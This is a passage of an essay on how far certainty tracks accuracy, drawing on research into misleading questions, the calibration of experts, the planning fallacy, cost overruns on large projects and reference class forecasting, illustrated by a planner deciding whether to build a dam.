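The students were almost equally confident about the ordinary and misleading questions, although they were right more than twice as often on the ordinary ones. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer from the same student was 60% for the ordinary questions. It was 43% for the misleading questions, so the reversal claim was true for those. For the whole test, half of which was misleading questions, the chance was 52%, so answers given with more confidence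 were still very slightly more likely to be right. On a set of questions chosen to be representative, it was 67%.

Koriat explains this by supposing that people think of a few considerations, choose the answer that most of them support, and feel more confident the more the considerations agree. One of the questions was whether Toronto or Venice is further north. The answer is Venice, but cold winters and the map of North America suggest Toronto. Suppose 80% of the considerations that might occur to people support Toronto, and each person thinks of three at random. About 90% of people will answer Toronto. For 57% of them, all three considerations will agree, compared with only 8% of the people who answer Venice. The people who are wrong will therefore tend to feel more confident than those who are right, although everyone reasons in the same way.

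Other laboratories have found the reversal too. *Confidence and memory* describes two experiments in which people studied lists of words from categories like birds, with the five most common examples left out. Using the same lists, the researchers found positive, zero and negative correlations between confidence and accuracy. Koriat has also found that people's feelings of knowing something they can't recall, and their predictions of what they will remember, similarly follow popular opinion.

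This kind of certainty can cost people money. *Can People Identify "Deceptive" or "Misleading" Items* (Koriat, 2017) describes an experiment in which people bet money on their answers. They bet more on right answers to ordinary questions, but lost money on misleading ones because they bet most when they were wrong. Asking a colleague may not help. *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) examines a rule that follows the more confident of two people. The rule did better than the better of the two on ordinary questions, but was harmful on misleading ones. Discussion in pairs had the same effects.

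### Recognising a misleading question

The reversal claim is useful to the planner only if she can tell that her question is misleading before she knows the answer. If she could, she would hardly need to consider how sure she feels. On Koriat's misleading questions, 69% of the answers were wrong, so she could do well by always switching to the other option.

Koriat tested whether a warning helps people spot misleading questions. Twenty students looked at pairs of lines or shapes and had to say which line was longer or which shape was larger. He told them that most people got certain pairs wrong and asked them to identify those pairs. They labeled 53% of the misleading pairs as misleading, but also 51% of the ordinary ones, which is no better than guessing. They were good at predicting which option most people would choose, but they couldn't tell when that choice was wrong.

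Telling people that exactly half the pairs were misleading didn't help either, and they failed again with general-knowledge questions unless they were told the right answers. They did better on problems where a quick intuitive answer is wrong and careful reasoning gives the right one. Other studies have found that even people who get such problems wrong take longer and feel less confident than they do on similar problems where the intuitive answer is right. Koriat argues that these problems are different because they involve two ways of thinking, whereas the mistake about Toronto comes from the same process that usually gives the right answer.

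A planner may therefore notice a slip that she could correct by doing the sum properly, but she is unlikely to notice when everything she knows about rivers supports the wrong answer. Her best clues probably come from outside her feeling of certainty, such as whether this river differs from the ones she learned from, or whether the experts who agree with her all rely on the same experience.

A group has another way to find misleading questions. In 2017 Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking people both for their answer and for how many others they think will give each answer. One of Koriat's misleading questions was whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. Suppose 35% of people say Canberra, but the average prediction is that only 20% will. The prediction is low because people who say Sydney expect nearly everyone to agree with them, and people who know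 the answer expect others to get it wrong. Canberra is more popular than predicted, so the method selects it. The method needs some people in the group who know the answer, like a participant of Koriat's who had lived in Canberra for most of his life. If the question is about a dam unlike any that exists, the group may not include anyone who knows.

### What produces the feeling

The faulty-process claim is about how people come to feel certain. In 1973, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the "illusion of validity", the unwarranted confidence people feel when their information fits together well. In one of their examples, people are more confident predicting the final average of a student whose first-year grades are all Bs than the final average of a student with many As and Cs. Consistent information is sometimes more informative, but it may be consistent only because it repeats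 itself. If a hydrologist and an engineer both recommend the dam based on the same river gauge, the planner will feel surer because they agree, although she has learned little about the river from the second report.

People also feel surer of answers that come quickly. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, the students were more confident of their faster answers to both ordinary and misleading questions. Faster answers were more often right on ordinary questions, so speed was a useful cue there, but they were more often wrong on misleading ones. Koriat also cites a 1993 experiment in which Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay showed people answers to general-knowledge questions before asking the questions. People later recalled those answers faster and with more confidence. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed how easily the answers came to mind.

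Valerie Thompson and colleagues asked participants to give the first answer that occurred to them, rate how right it felt, and then think for as long as they liked. When the first answer felt right, participants spent less time reconsidering it and were less likely to change it. This fits Spatan's suggestion that calm is a signal to stop inquiring.

The experiments show that a planner can feel as sure when she has considered only one side as when she has good reason to be sure, so her certainty is poor evidence that she has looked for alternatives. They don't show that certainty usually means the reasoning went wrong. Speed and consistency are good cues to accuracy on most questions, and a planner who feels sure because six independent studies agree has good reason to.

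Interrupting an easy train of thought can also cause errors. Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the story is about Noah. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports that people were more likely to notice the mistake when the question was in a hard-to-read font. But the same font made them less likely to give the right answer to a question with no mistake, because they relied less on the first answer that came to mind, even when it was correct.

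## How well calibrated experts are

Most people in laboratory experiments answer questions that have nothing to do with their work. A planner judging a dam has years of training and a reputation to protect, so she may know better how far to trust her certainty. Researchers who checked this in several professions found that some experts are far too sure of themselves and others aren't sure enough.

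### National security officials

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were attending four advanced military colleges and took the survey in 19 sessions between 2015 and 2023. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 judgements. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

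Statements that the experts gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time (58% according to the article's introduction). Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The Brier score measures what this overconfidence costs. For answers of 90% with a hit rate of 57%, the average score is

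0.57 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.43 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.354

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.250. The officials' mean score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.250, so most would have done better by answering 50% every time. About one in six did worse than they could have expected to do by picking probabilities at random.

Nearly all participants (96%) would have scored better if they had been less certain of every judgement. Luck can't explain a share this large. Each person judged so few statements that, even in a perfectly calibrated group, about half would have scored better by being slightly less certain, just because of which statements happened to be false.

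Statements the officials rated 80% likely to be true were true 55% of the time, and those they rated 95% likely were true 62% of the time. The officials knew enough about the subject to tell likelier claims from less likely ones, though not nearly as well as their ratings implied. These results strongly support the discount claim, but they count against the reversal claim because the officials were still right more often when they were more certain.

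Friedman found that officials who gave more extreme answers on average had worse Brier scores than their more cautious classmates. This doesn't show a reversal, because being more certain than your knowledge justifies worsens your score even if you know as much as anyone else. Suppose two officials are each right about 60% of the statements. One always claims to be 60% sure and scores 0.24, while the other always claims to be 90% sure and scores a worse 0.33. A minister who hears from both should take the second official's percentages less seriously, but can't conclude that she is wrong more often. Friedman's result also compares people, whereas the reversal claim compares judgements.

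### Asking about one answer at a time

The officials were also more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. Their answers of 90% were too high by 33 points, and their answers of 10% were too low by 22. To check that the choice of statements didn't cause this, Friedman gave some officials a question and others its opposite. For example, one group estimated the chances that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other estimated the reverse. The two groups' average answers should add up to about 100%, but over 280 questions they added up to 110% on average.

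Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. His example is from 2002, when American analysts judged that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The tubes were for conventional rockets. He thinks it might have helped the analysts to compare the possible uses of the tubes instead of asking how likely it was that Iraq was building nuclear weapons.

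This experiment gives the faulty-process claim some support, because the officials' answers depended on which possibility the question mentioned. A planner who asks herself only "Is the dam best?" may give the dam a higher probability than she would if she had to divide 100% among the dam, the smaller works and everything else she might build.

### A two-minute warning

Before some of the surveys, 689 randomly chosen officials read an account of how overconfident earlier groups had been, with a graph of those groups' results. Another 643 did not. Reading the account took two minutes on average. The officials who read it scored 0.274, and the others scored 0.291.

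The warning worked almost entirely by making officials more cautious. The average distance of their answers from 50% fell from 28 points to 23, and Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to this change. Warned officials still did worse than someone who says 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* reports that the colleges were impressed enough to build the training into their core curricula.

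All these figures come from quick survey answers. Officials at work may have weeks to study a question and can consult documents and colleagues. Friedman therefore treats the answers as measures of intuition. He argues that intuition still matters, because first impressions influence later analysis and leaders sometimes skip the analysis. His example is the invasion of Iraq, which senior members of the Bush administration chose on the intuitive assumption that American forces could easily stabilise the country afterwards.

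Friedman also chose the questions, so their difficulty may explain some of the overconfidence. But the officials' expertise seems to have done little to prevent it. When 775 people recruited online took one of the same surveys, they were about as overconfident as the officials.

### Analysts whose managers check their work

Results from real intelligence reports are very different. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of the reports only, the analysts gave each forecast a number from 0 to 10, so "almost certain" might be 9 out of 10. Experts from outside the division later worked out which events had happened.

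The analysts' forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.074, compared with the 0.240 they would have scored by always stating the overall frequency of the events. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. The analysts were underconfident, meaning that their probabilities were less extreme than their accuracy justified.

Mandel and Barnes then looked for a correction that would make the analysts' numbers match the outcomes more closely. The best one available on the analysts' own scale changed 7.5 out of 10 to 9, and 9 out of 10 to 10. It reduced the typical gap between stated and actual frequencies from about 13 percentage points to under 5. They tested the correction on the same forecasts they used to derive it, so it would probably do less well on new ones. They also warn other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own records.

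Friedman recommends treating something that seems likely as closer to 60% than to 90%. That would help Friedman's officials but harm underconfident analysts. Suppose that when an analyst says 90%, the event happens 98% of the time. Her average Brier score on those forecasts is 0.026. If she cut each forecast to 60%, her score would worsen to 0.164, more than six times as high.

One possible explanation for the difference is that the analysts had easier questions. They wrote their own forecasts, such as that two countries were very unlikely to launch an offensive war in the next six months. The study also left out forecasts with unclear outcomes or without a number. But counting the unclear outcomes as partly right or undecided raised the mean score only to 0.090, and treating the missing numbers as 50% raised it only to 0.097. Easy questions don't account well for the underconfidence either,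 since it was greater on the harder forecasts. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes's follow-up, covered another 2,013 forecasts made in words such as "likely". It again found good calibration with some underconfidence, and no support for the idea that the topics were easy.

The way the analysts worked is a more plausible explanation. A manager reviewed each forecast, colleagues often contributed, and the analysts had to be able to defend their conclusions to senior officials. They were most underconfident on important questions, which suggests they were careful not to overstate what they knew. Friedman accepts that an organisation may correct, or even overcorrect, its members' overconfidence.

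If that is right, a planner needs to know whether her figure of 90% is her first reaction to the river studies or her estimate after two sceptical reviewers have questioned it. In the second case, the organisation may already have made the correction she has in mind. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that telling analysts indiscriminately to beware of overconfidence may mainly make them underconfident and leave decision makers with vaguer advice.

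The Canadian results don't show that intelligence agencies in general are underconfident. Friedman describes a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 American intelligence judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons. The judgements were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner studied 99 forecasts by American analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

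### Political experts and a forecasting tournament

The best-known study of expert forecasts is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long-term survey of political experts, published in 2005. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) report in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that Tetlock's experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average. The gap was over 20 points for long-term forecasts in their own field and about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside it. People who forecast outside their field were no less accurate than those who claimed to be experts in it. A water planner judging a dam is making a long-term forecast in her own field, the kind of forecast with the larger gap.

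Moore, Tetlock and colleagues studied a later group that did much better. The Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election. The volunteers were well educated and followed the news, but the organisers hadn't chosen them for expertise in the topics. On average, they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time.

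They also stayed well calibrated as they learned more. As a question's closing date approached, their confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate. Oskamp's judges, by contrast, had grown much more confident but hardly more accurate.

Forecasters in the tournament said they were absolutely certain in 7.8% of their forecasts, and they were right in 84% of those cases. They were right more often, 90% of the time, when they were 95% sure. The most confident forecasts were especially unreliable soon after a question opened, when forecasters had less information.

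This is much weaker than a general reversal, because 84% is still far above the overall hit rate of 63.3%. A forecaster who felt absolutely certain had good reason to lower her forecast but no reason to bet against it. The figures also don't show that the same person was right less often when she felt certain, because they combine forecasts by many people, and those who often say 100% may differ from those who say 95%.

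### Doctors and the leaders of clinical trials

Doctors often have to act on a diagnosis before anyone can confirm it. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which 69 doctors in specialist training diagnosed written cases and rated their confidence. They got 341 diagnoses right and 473 wrong. Like the officials, they were overconfident on average, but their confidence was still informative, averaging 6.2 when they were right and 5.2 when they were wrong.

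Half of the doctors received feedback, but it didn't improve their calibration. They were about as overconfident as the other doctors on the cases they got wrong, and more underconfident on the cases they got right. A planner who responds to past errors by doubting everything could likewise come to trust her good judgements less and her bad ones about as much as before.

Researchers who lead clinical trials tend to be too optimistic about them. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, they gave an average chance of 72% that a trial would close on time, but only 13% of the trials did. Their Brier score for these forecasts was 0.52, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. They did better at predicting whether a trial would achieve its main scientific result, with a score of 0.25. Given one trial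 that achieved this result and one that didn't, they would have given the successful trial the higher chance about 77% of the time. So they had some ability to tell which trials were more likely to succeed, even though their scores were no better than if they had always said 50%.

The errors about closing dates mostly reflect optimism rather than excessive certainty. One can occur without the other, as the forecasts of finance chiefs show more clearly.

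### Finance chiefs

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) covers over 13,300 stock market forecasts made from 2001 to 2011 by American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers. Every quarter, the executives predicted the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing it. The ranges contained the actual return 36.3% of the time. Even in the calmest quarters, they contained it only 59% of the time.

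Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the surveys to 2017. In the new ones, the ranges contained the return only 24.0% of the time, which lowered the figure for the whole period to 31.5%. The executives' expected return and the actual return both averaged about 5.0%, so they weren't too optimistic. But their ranges were too narrow, averaging 14.3 percentage points wide. A range wide enough to contain 80% of past yearly returns would have been 40.6 points wide.

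The hit rates are less precise than the number of forecasts suggests, because all the executives who answer in a given quarter are predicting the same return, and one crash can make them all wrong. In an early 2008 survey, none of the 280 executives' ranges contained the next year's return. Only 5% to 8% of those invited usually reply, and they may not be typical. The width of the ranges is better evidence, because the executives could have checked their ranges against past returns before forecasting.

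Executives' overconfidence may affect what their companies do. Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who gave narrow forecast ranges for the market also gave narrow ranges for their own companies' projects. Their companies tended to invest more and rely more on debt, though the data can't show that overconfidence was the cause.

The executives learned from their mistakes, but slowly. Boutros and colleagues found that after a miss they widened their next range by almost 15%, or only about 2 points. By the ninth miss they didn't widen it at all. Those who started out most overconfident adjusted least, by 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for the least overconfident. Boutros and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the executives' initial beliefs. Someone who is sure that the market varies little will see a large fall as a freak event.

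### Regular environments and prompt feedback

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Klein for studying skilled professionals such as firefighters. They agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough for past cases to guide judgements about new ones, and the expert must have been able to learn its patterns through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Without these conditions, a person can feel just as sure, but her confidence is weak evidence that she is right.

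Weather follows patterns, and weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. Moore and colleagues cite meteorologists whose next-day rain forecasts had a Brier score of 0.13. Tetlock's experts lacked timely, clear feedback, and people who forecast politics years ahead have few chances to learn from similar cases.

| Group | Feedback on forecasts | Certainty compared with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
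| Weather forecasters | Next day | Close match |
| Tournament volunteers | Regular scores as questions closed | About 2 points too sure |
| Finance chiefs | Market return after a year | 80% ranges contained 32% of returns |
| Tetlock's experts, long-term forecasts in their own field | Late and often unclear | Over 20 points too sure |
| Canadian analysts | No systematic scores | Not sure enough |

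The finance chiefs show why Kahneman and Klein need both conditions. They can compare their forecasts with the market's actual return every year, but one year's return is a poor guide to the next. An unpredictable environment limits how accurate people can be, but they can still avoid overstating their accuracy. The finance chiefs could still have been well calibrated by giving wide ranges.

Feedback also doesn't explain all the differences between the groups. The Canadian analysts received no systematic scores and weren't overconfident. The tournament volunteers did receive scores, but Moore and colleagues found that they were well calibrated from the start and no better after three years. The volunteers may have benefited from knowing they would be scored. They also had to divide 100% among a question's possible outcomes, which makes it harder to fix on one. Those who took an hour of training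 before the forecasting year were less overconfident throughout it, with the gap between confidence and accuracy falling from 4.3 points to 2.0 among people working alone.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, so they don't rule out good judgement by other means. Review by a manager or a rule that requires people to list alternatives can help when experience is not enough. Practice in forecasting may also matter more than knowledge of the subject when a situation is new. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that a group of non-experts with practice in forecasting appears to have outperformed specialists in infectious disease modelling on several pandemic forecasts.

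A one-off strategic choice, such as whether to build a large dam, meets neither condition. The planner has few similar cases to learn from, and she may retire before anyone knows whether the dam was right. Some of the smaller judgements behind her decision are more like weather forecasts. If she has predicted the river's monthly flow for twenty years and checked each prediction against the gauge, her certainty about next month's flow may deserve a lot of trust. She can't use that record to judge how much to trust her certainty that the region will still need the dam in eighty years.

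## How confident plans turn out

People usually miss the dates and budgets they set themselves, even though they help to carry out their own plans. A planner can work late to meet a deadline or trim a design to stay within budget. This control should make her predictions easier to fulfil than a finance chief's forecast of the stock market or an intelligence analyst's forecast of a war.

### Students and their deadlines

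In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky gave the name "planning fallacy" to people's belief that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. On average, the students expected to take 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

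In two further studies, students said how certain they were of finishing by the date they had predicted.

| Task | Average certainty | Share finished on time |
|---|---|---|
| School projects, first study | 74% | 37% |
| Other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 70% | 43% |
| School projects, second study | 84% | 44% |

The same researchers later asked students for the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% likely to finish. The essay *Planning Fallacy* gives the results, published in 1995. Only 13% of students finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date, and 45% by their 99% date. A 99% forecast that comes true 45% of the time has a Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.54, more than twice the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

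This strongly supports the discount claim but doesn't support the reversal claim. In the first study in the table, the surer students were somewhat more likely to finish on time, and in the second, certainty was not significantly related to whether students finished on time.

Some evidence also supports the faulty-process claim. Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% about what might go wrong, and 1% about past problems. More planning can make predictions less accurate. *Planning Fallacy* describes an experiment in which people who first wrote detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while others expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. Working out every stage of the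 dam may likewise make a planner feel surer.

### The record of large projects

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) analysed 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. It compared each project's final construction cost, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate when the decision to build was made. The average overrun was 24% for roads, 40% for rail and 85% for dams. Rail projects also attracted 34% fewer passengers than forecast, but benefit forecasts for roads, bridges, buildings and power plants were fairly accurate on average.

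The database has since grown to more than 16,000 projects of about 24 kinds, according to Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), an interview with Flyvbjerg's co-author. Quickbase's *Why big projects fail* reports that fewer than half came in on budget. According to Flyvbjerg in Thought Economics, 8.5% met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

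Even good forecasters would often miss at least one of the three targets. If each estimate had an even chance of being too optimistic and the errors were independent, 25% of projects would meet both budget and schedule, and 12.5% would meet all three targets. The actual shares are far lower, but the headline failure rate of 99.5% should be compared with the 87.5% expected under these assumptions, not with zero. The 99.5% also includes projects that are only 1% over budget along with those that cost five times their estimate.

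strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* quotes Flyvbjerg and Gardner's finding that 18% of IT projects run more than 50% over budget, and that those projects run over by 447% on average. These projects alone add about 80 percentage points to the average overrun for all IT projects, so a planner who thinks only about the typical result will underestimate the average cost.

Flyvbjerg and Bester included every project of eight types for which they could get reliable documents. They suspect that results across all such projects are worse than in their sample, because owners of badly run projects often don't release the figures. Only 327 of the 2,062 projects had data on both costs and benefits, and the benefit data usually covered the first year of operation.

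Comparing estimates with results also doesn't show how certain anyone felt. Whether the overruns give a planner a reason to distrust her own certainty depends on what caused them.

### Optimism, deception or selection

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) gives two explanations for why planners underestimate costs. They may be deluded and believe their low estimates, or they may know that the real cost will be higher but publish a low figure to win approval. *Explaining cost overruns of large-scale transportation infrastructure projects using a signalling game* (2013) shows how such deception can arise when a promoter knows more about a project than the government paying for it.

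A third explanation, from Eliasson and Fosgerau's *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013), is that governments tend to approve projects whose costs forecasters happened to underestimate, even if forecasts are unbiased. This is the optimizer's curse applied to public works. Suppose every proposed road will cost 100, and its estimate is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120. If a ministry approves only roads with estimates of 100 or less, half the approved roads overrun by 25% and the rest come in on budget. The average overrun is 12.5%, although nobody was optimistic or dishonest.

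The explanations make different predictions about estimates that the database doesn't contain.

| Cause of overruns | Planner's private cost estimate | Cost estimates for rejected projects |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Too low | Too low |
| Deception | Roughly right | Too low in public |
| Selection | Right on average across all proposals | Too high on average |

Optimism gives the planner the best reason to treat her own certainty as a warning sign, because she would feel sure of a plan whose problems she hadn't imagined. If the cause is deception, readers of her report should be suspicious, and so should she if her certainty rests on a contractor's figures. Selection is a reason to raise the cost estimate of whichever plan she picks, however certain she feels.

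All three probably play a part. Selection can't explain one of the experiments by Buehler and colleagues, in which every student had to do the same computer assignment. Students given no special instructions expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8. A wish to impress the researchers doesn't seem to explain the optimism either, since students in an earlier study were just as optimistic when they knew someone would check their accuracy. However, a commenter on *Planning Fallacy* cites an experiment in which anonymous predictions showed no such bias.

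There is also direct evidence of deception. Flyvbjerg and Bester report that executives who misled investors about the cost and completion date of two nuclear reactors in South Carolina pleaded guilty to fraud.

Flyvbjerg and Bester mainly attribute the errors to bias, partly because the errors have been in the same direction for 86 years. Selection would also produce this pattern, because each round of approvals would again favour underestimates. They accept that selection probably affects their data somewhat. But selection alone could produce an average overrun of 85% only if the errors were much larger than those in the road example, where no road can overrun by more than 25%.

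Researchers also disagree about whether such estimates are useful. Flyvbjerg and Bester call the usual analyses "worse than worthless" because they mislead decision makers about the return on a project. Flyvbjerg (2014) argues in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects and Why* that the worst projects get built instead of the best, which he calls "survival of the unfittest". Eliasson and Fosgerau reply, using examples from a database of projects, that the ratio of benefits to costs is still useful for choosing between projects even when both are highly uncertain. Both positions can be right in different cases. If every dam overruns by 85%, the dam with the lowest estimate is still the cheapest, but comparing uncorrected estimates for dams and roads will favour dams.

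### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two ways to forecast. A planner who takes the inside view works out how her own project will unfold, while one who takes the outside view asks how similar projects turned out. Reference class forecasting, which Flyvbjerg helped to develop, turns the outside view into a procedure.

1. The planner estimates the cost of her dam in the usual way and gets $1 billion.
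2. She finds completed dams with reliable records of both the estimated and the final cost. This is her reference class.
3. She calculates how far each one went over its estimate and puts the overruns in order.
4. She decides what risk of exceeding the budget she can accept, and raises her estimate to match.
5. She makes similar corrections to the expected benefits and to the rival plans.

Suppose she finds ten dams, with cost overruns of −5%, 0%, 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 70%, 100%, 170% and 400%. (The figures are invented, but their average of 85% matches the real average for dams.) Half the overruns were 35% or less and the other half were 50% or more, so she would have an even chance of staying within a budget of about $1.43 billion. Eight of the ten dams at most doubled in cost, so she would need $2 billion for an 80% chance. An average overrun would bring the cost to $1.85 billion.

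If the dam's benefits are worth $1.6 billion, her first cost estimate implies a gain of $0.6 billion. The dam still looks worthwhile at the median cost, but it loses $0.25 billion at the average cost. If she cares only about expected value, she should use the average to decide whether to build, because it accounts for the small chance of a 400% overrun.

The smaller works seemed less attractive at first, with a cost of $0.9 billion and benefits of $1.3 billion. If such works overrun by 20% on average, they will cost $1.08 billion and still yield a gain of $0.22 billion. The correction reverses the planner's choice because dams overrun more than smaller works do.

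Britain and Denmark require this method for some public projects. Flyvbjerg and Bester cite eight evaluations, published between 2010 and 2017, as confirming its value and accuracy, but Flyvbjerg is one of the method's developers.

Using past experience to predict how long a task will take can remove optimistic bias without making individual predictions more accurate. Buehler and colleagues asked some students to recall how early they usually finished assignments, then describe how a new assignment might end up taking just as long. These students predicted an average of 7.0 days and took an average of 7.0. Sixty per cent finished by the time they had predicted, compared with 29% of those who received no such instructions. But their predictions were still wrong by 1.9 days on average, against 1.8 for the other group. The errors cancelled out because about as many students were now too pessimistic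 as too optimistic. Asking students only to recall past assignments, without connecting them to the new one, didn't remove the bias.

A ministry can get its budgets right on average by using a reference class of similar past projects, but a planner can't tell from it whether her own dam will cost five times its estimate.

An evaluation should also check whether the higher estimate changed what people spent. If a ministry doubles every budget, fewer projects will exceed their budgets, even if the forecasts are no better. The larger budgets may also encourage waste. In the experiment with the computer assignment, changing students' predictions didn't affect when they finished, but giving them two weeks instead of one raised the average finishing time from 4.3 days to 9.1. If a generous budget works like a generous deadline, keeping the extra money in a separate reserve would be safer than giving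 it to the project manager.

The outside view can also be too pessimistic. Students who predicted when someone else would finish the computer assignment overestimated the time by 1.7 days, while the people doing it underestimated by 1.3. The people doing it remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but they finished this assignment much earlier. Memory was a better guide in a case from *Planning Fallacy*. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they remembered usually doing.

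### Choosing the reference class

The planner still has to decide which past dams are similar to hers, and an overconfident planner can choose ones that favor her plan. Suppose she drops the two worst dams from her list because one ran into bad rock and the other was built during high inflation. The average overrun falls from 85% to 35%, and the expected loss of $0.25 billion becomes an expected gain of $0.25 billion.

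A planner's reasons for excluding other dams from her forecast may well be true. Buehler and colleagues found that students blamed their own missed target dates on more temporary and specific causes than they gave for a friend's. Flyvbjerg and Bester describe a rail executive who blamed an overrun on delays, unexpected geology and inflation. They accepted all three explanations but pointed out that he had been optimistic about each of these risks. If the planner excludes every dam that had bad luck, she is forecasting what hers will cost if nothing goes wrong.

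Dams and roads have very different overruns, so a planner has to notice which she is building, and *Planning Fallacy* can't be quite right to advise forecasters to ignore all the special properties of a project. A narrower class of past projects can be better still if its defining feature affects costs, though it contains fewer projects and so gives a less reliable average. Flyvbjerg and Bester found only a few small differences by place and period, so the age or location of a dam is a weak reason to exclude it. The planner can also set her criteria before she looks at the overruns, or ask someone with no stake in the dam to choose them.

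Selection complicates the choice too. All the dams in her list won approval, so their overruns may partly come from a process that favours low estimates. If so, the same correction is too large for a proposal that nobody has yet selected. In the road example, the approved roads overran by 12.5%, but if the ministry had built every proposal the average would have been only about 3%. (It is above zero because an estimate of 80 for a road that costs 100 counts as a 25% overrun, while an estimate of 120 counts as an underrun of only 17%.)

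### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that underestimating difficulties could be useful. He argued that people also underestimate their ability to solve problems, so if they foresaw every obstacle, they would turn down projects they could complete. In his account, a "Hiding Hand" conceals the obstacles until it is too late to withdraw. One of his examples was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh, which lost its supply of bamboo soon after it opened and survived by finding other sources.

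If Hirschman is right, a planner who learns to distrust her certainty may abandon good plans. Correcting only her cost estimates would be especially harmful. Flyvbjerg and Bester mention Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than planned but brought 90% more benefit. Suppose planners had expected such a bridge to return 1.2 for every 1 spent. Correcting only the cost would have lowered the expected return to 0.83 and stopped the project, while correcting the benefit as well would have raised it to 1.57.

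Flyvbjerg and Bester tested Hirschman's theory that unexpected benefits usually make up for unexpected costs. In 80% of projects they did not, and the gains from the other 20% were too small to offset the shortfall. Flyvbjerg calls the theory unfounded and thinks it has corrupted both research and policy on large projects.

Hirschman's defenders could reply that first-year benefits don't capture problem-solving that pays off over decades, and that planners' own measures of benefit leave out gains they didn't foresee. They could also object that the test compares results with forecasts and doesn't measure whether a project was worth its cost. Planners typically overestimate the ratio of benefits to costs by between 50% and 200%, according to Flyvbjerg and Bester's figures. A project with a forecast ratio of 3 would then have an actual ratio between 1 and 2, so it could fall well short of its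 forecast and still be worth building.

But this last reply doesn't show that ignorance helped. If the true return was 2, an accurate forecast would also have justified the project. Underestimating the cost helps only if the planner would otherwise have rejected a worthwhile project because she undervalued its benefits or was too timid. Judging by the data, planners seldom undervalued the benefits of projects that went ahead.

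Records of finished projects can show the harm done by misplaced certainty, but they contain almost no information about the benefits lost to too much doubt. When a planner rejects a good dam, Flyvbjerg has no final cost or first-year benefit to collect. Suppose a ministry turns down ten dams, six of which would have gained 100 each and four of which would have lost 60 each. It gives up a total gain of 360, yet nobody can point to a failed project.

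## Experiments on acting on doubt

Experiments can measure the harm done by too much doubt as well as by too much certainty. A researcher can ask a randomly chosen group of people to question their own judgement, leave the others alone, and score everyone on the same task. Psychologists have tested several remedies for overconfidence this way. They have also studied whether people try too hard to keep their options open, and whether feeling certain has benefits that a doubter would lose.

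### Listing reasons against

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people become too sure of an answer because they neglect the evidence against it. They gave 73 volunteers two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten scored questions, the volunteers just chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right. For the next ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated how strong each reason was, which took about three minutes per question.

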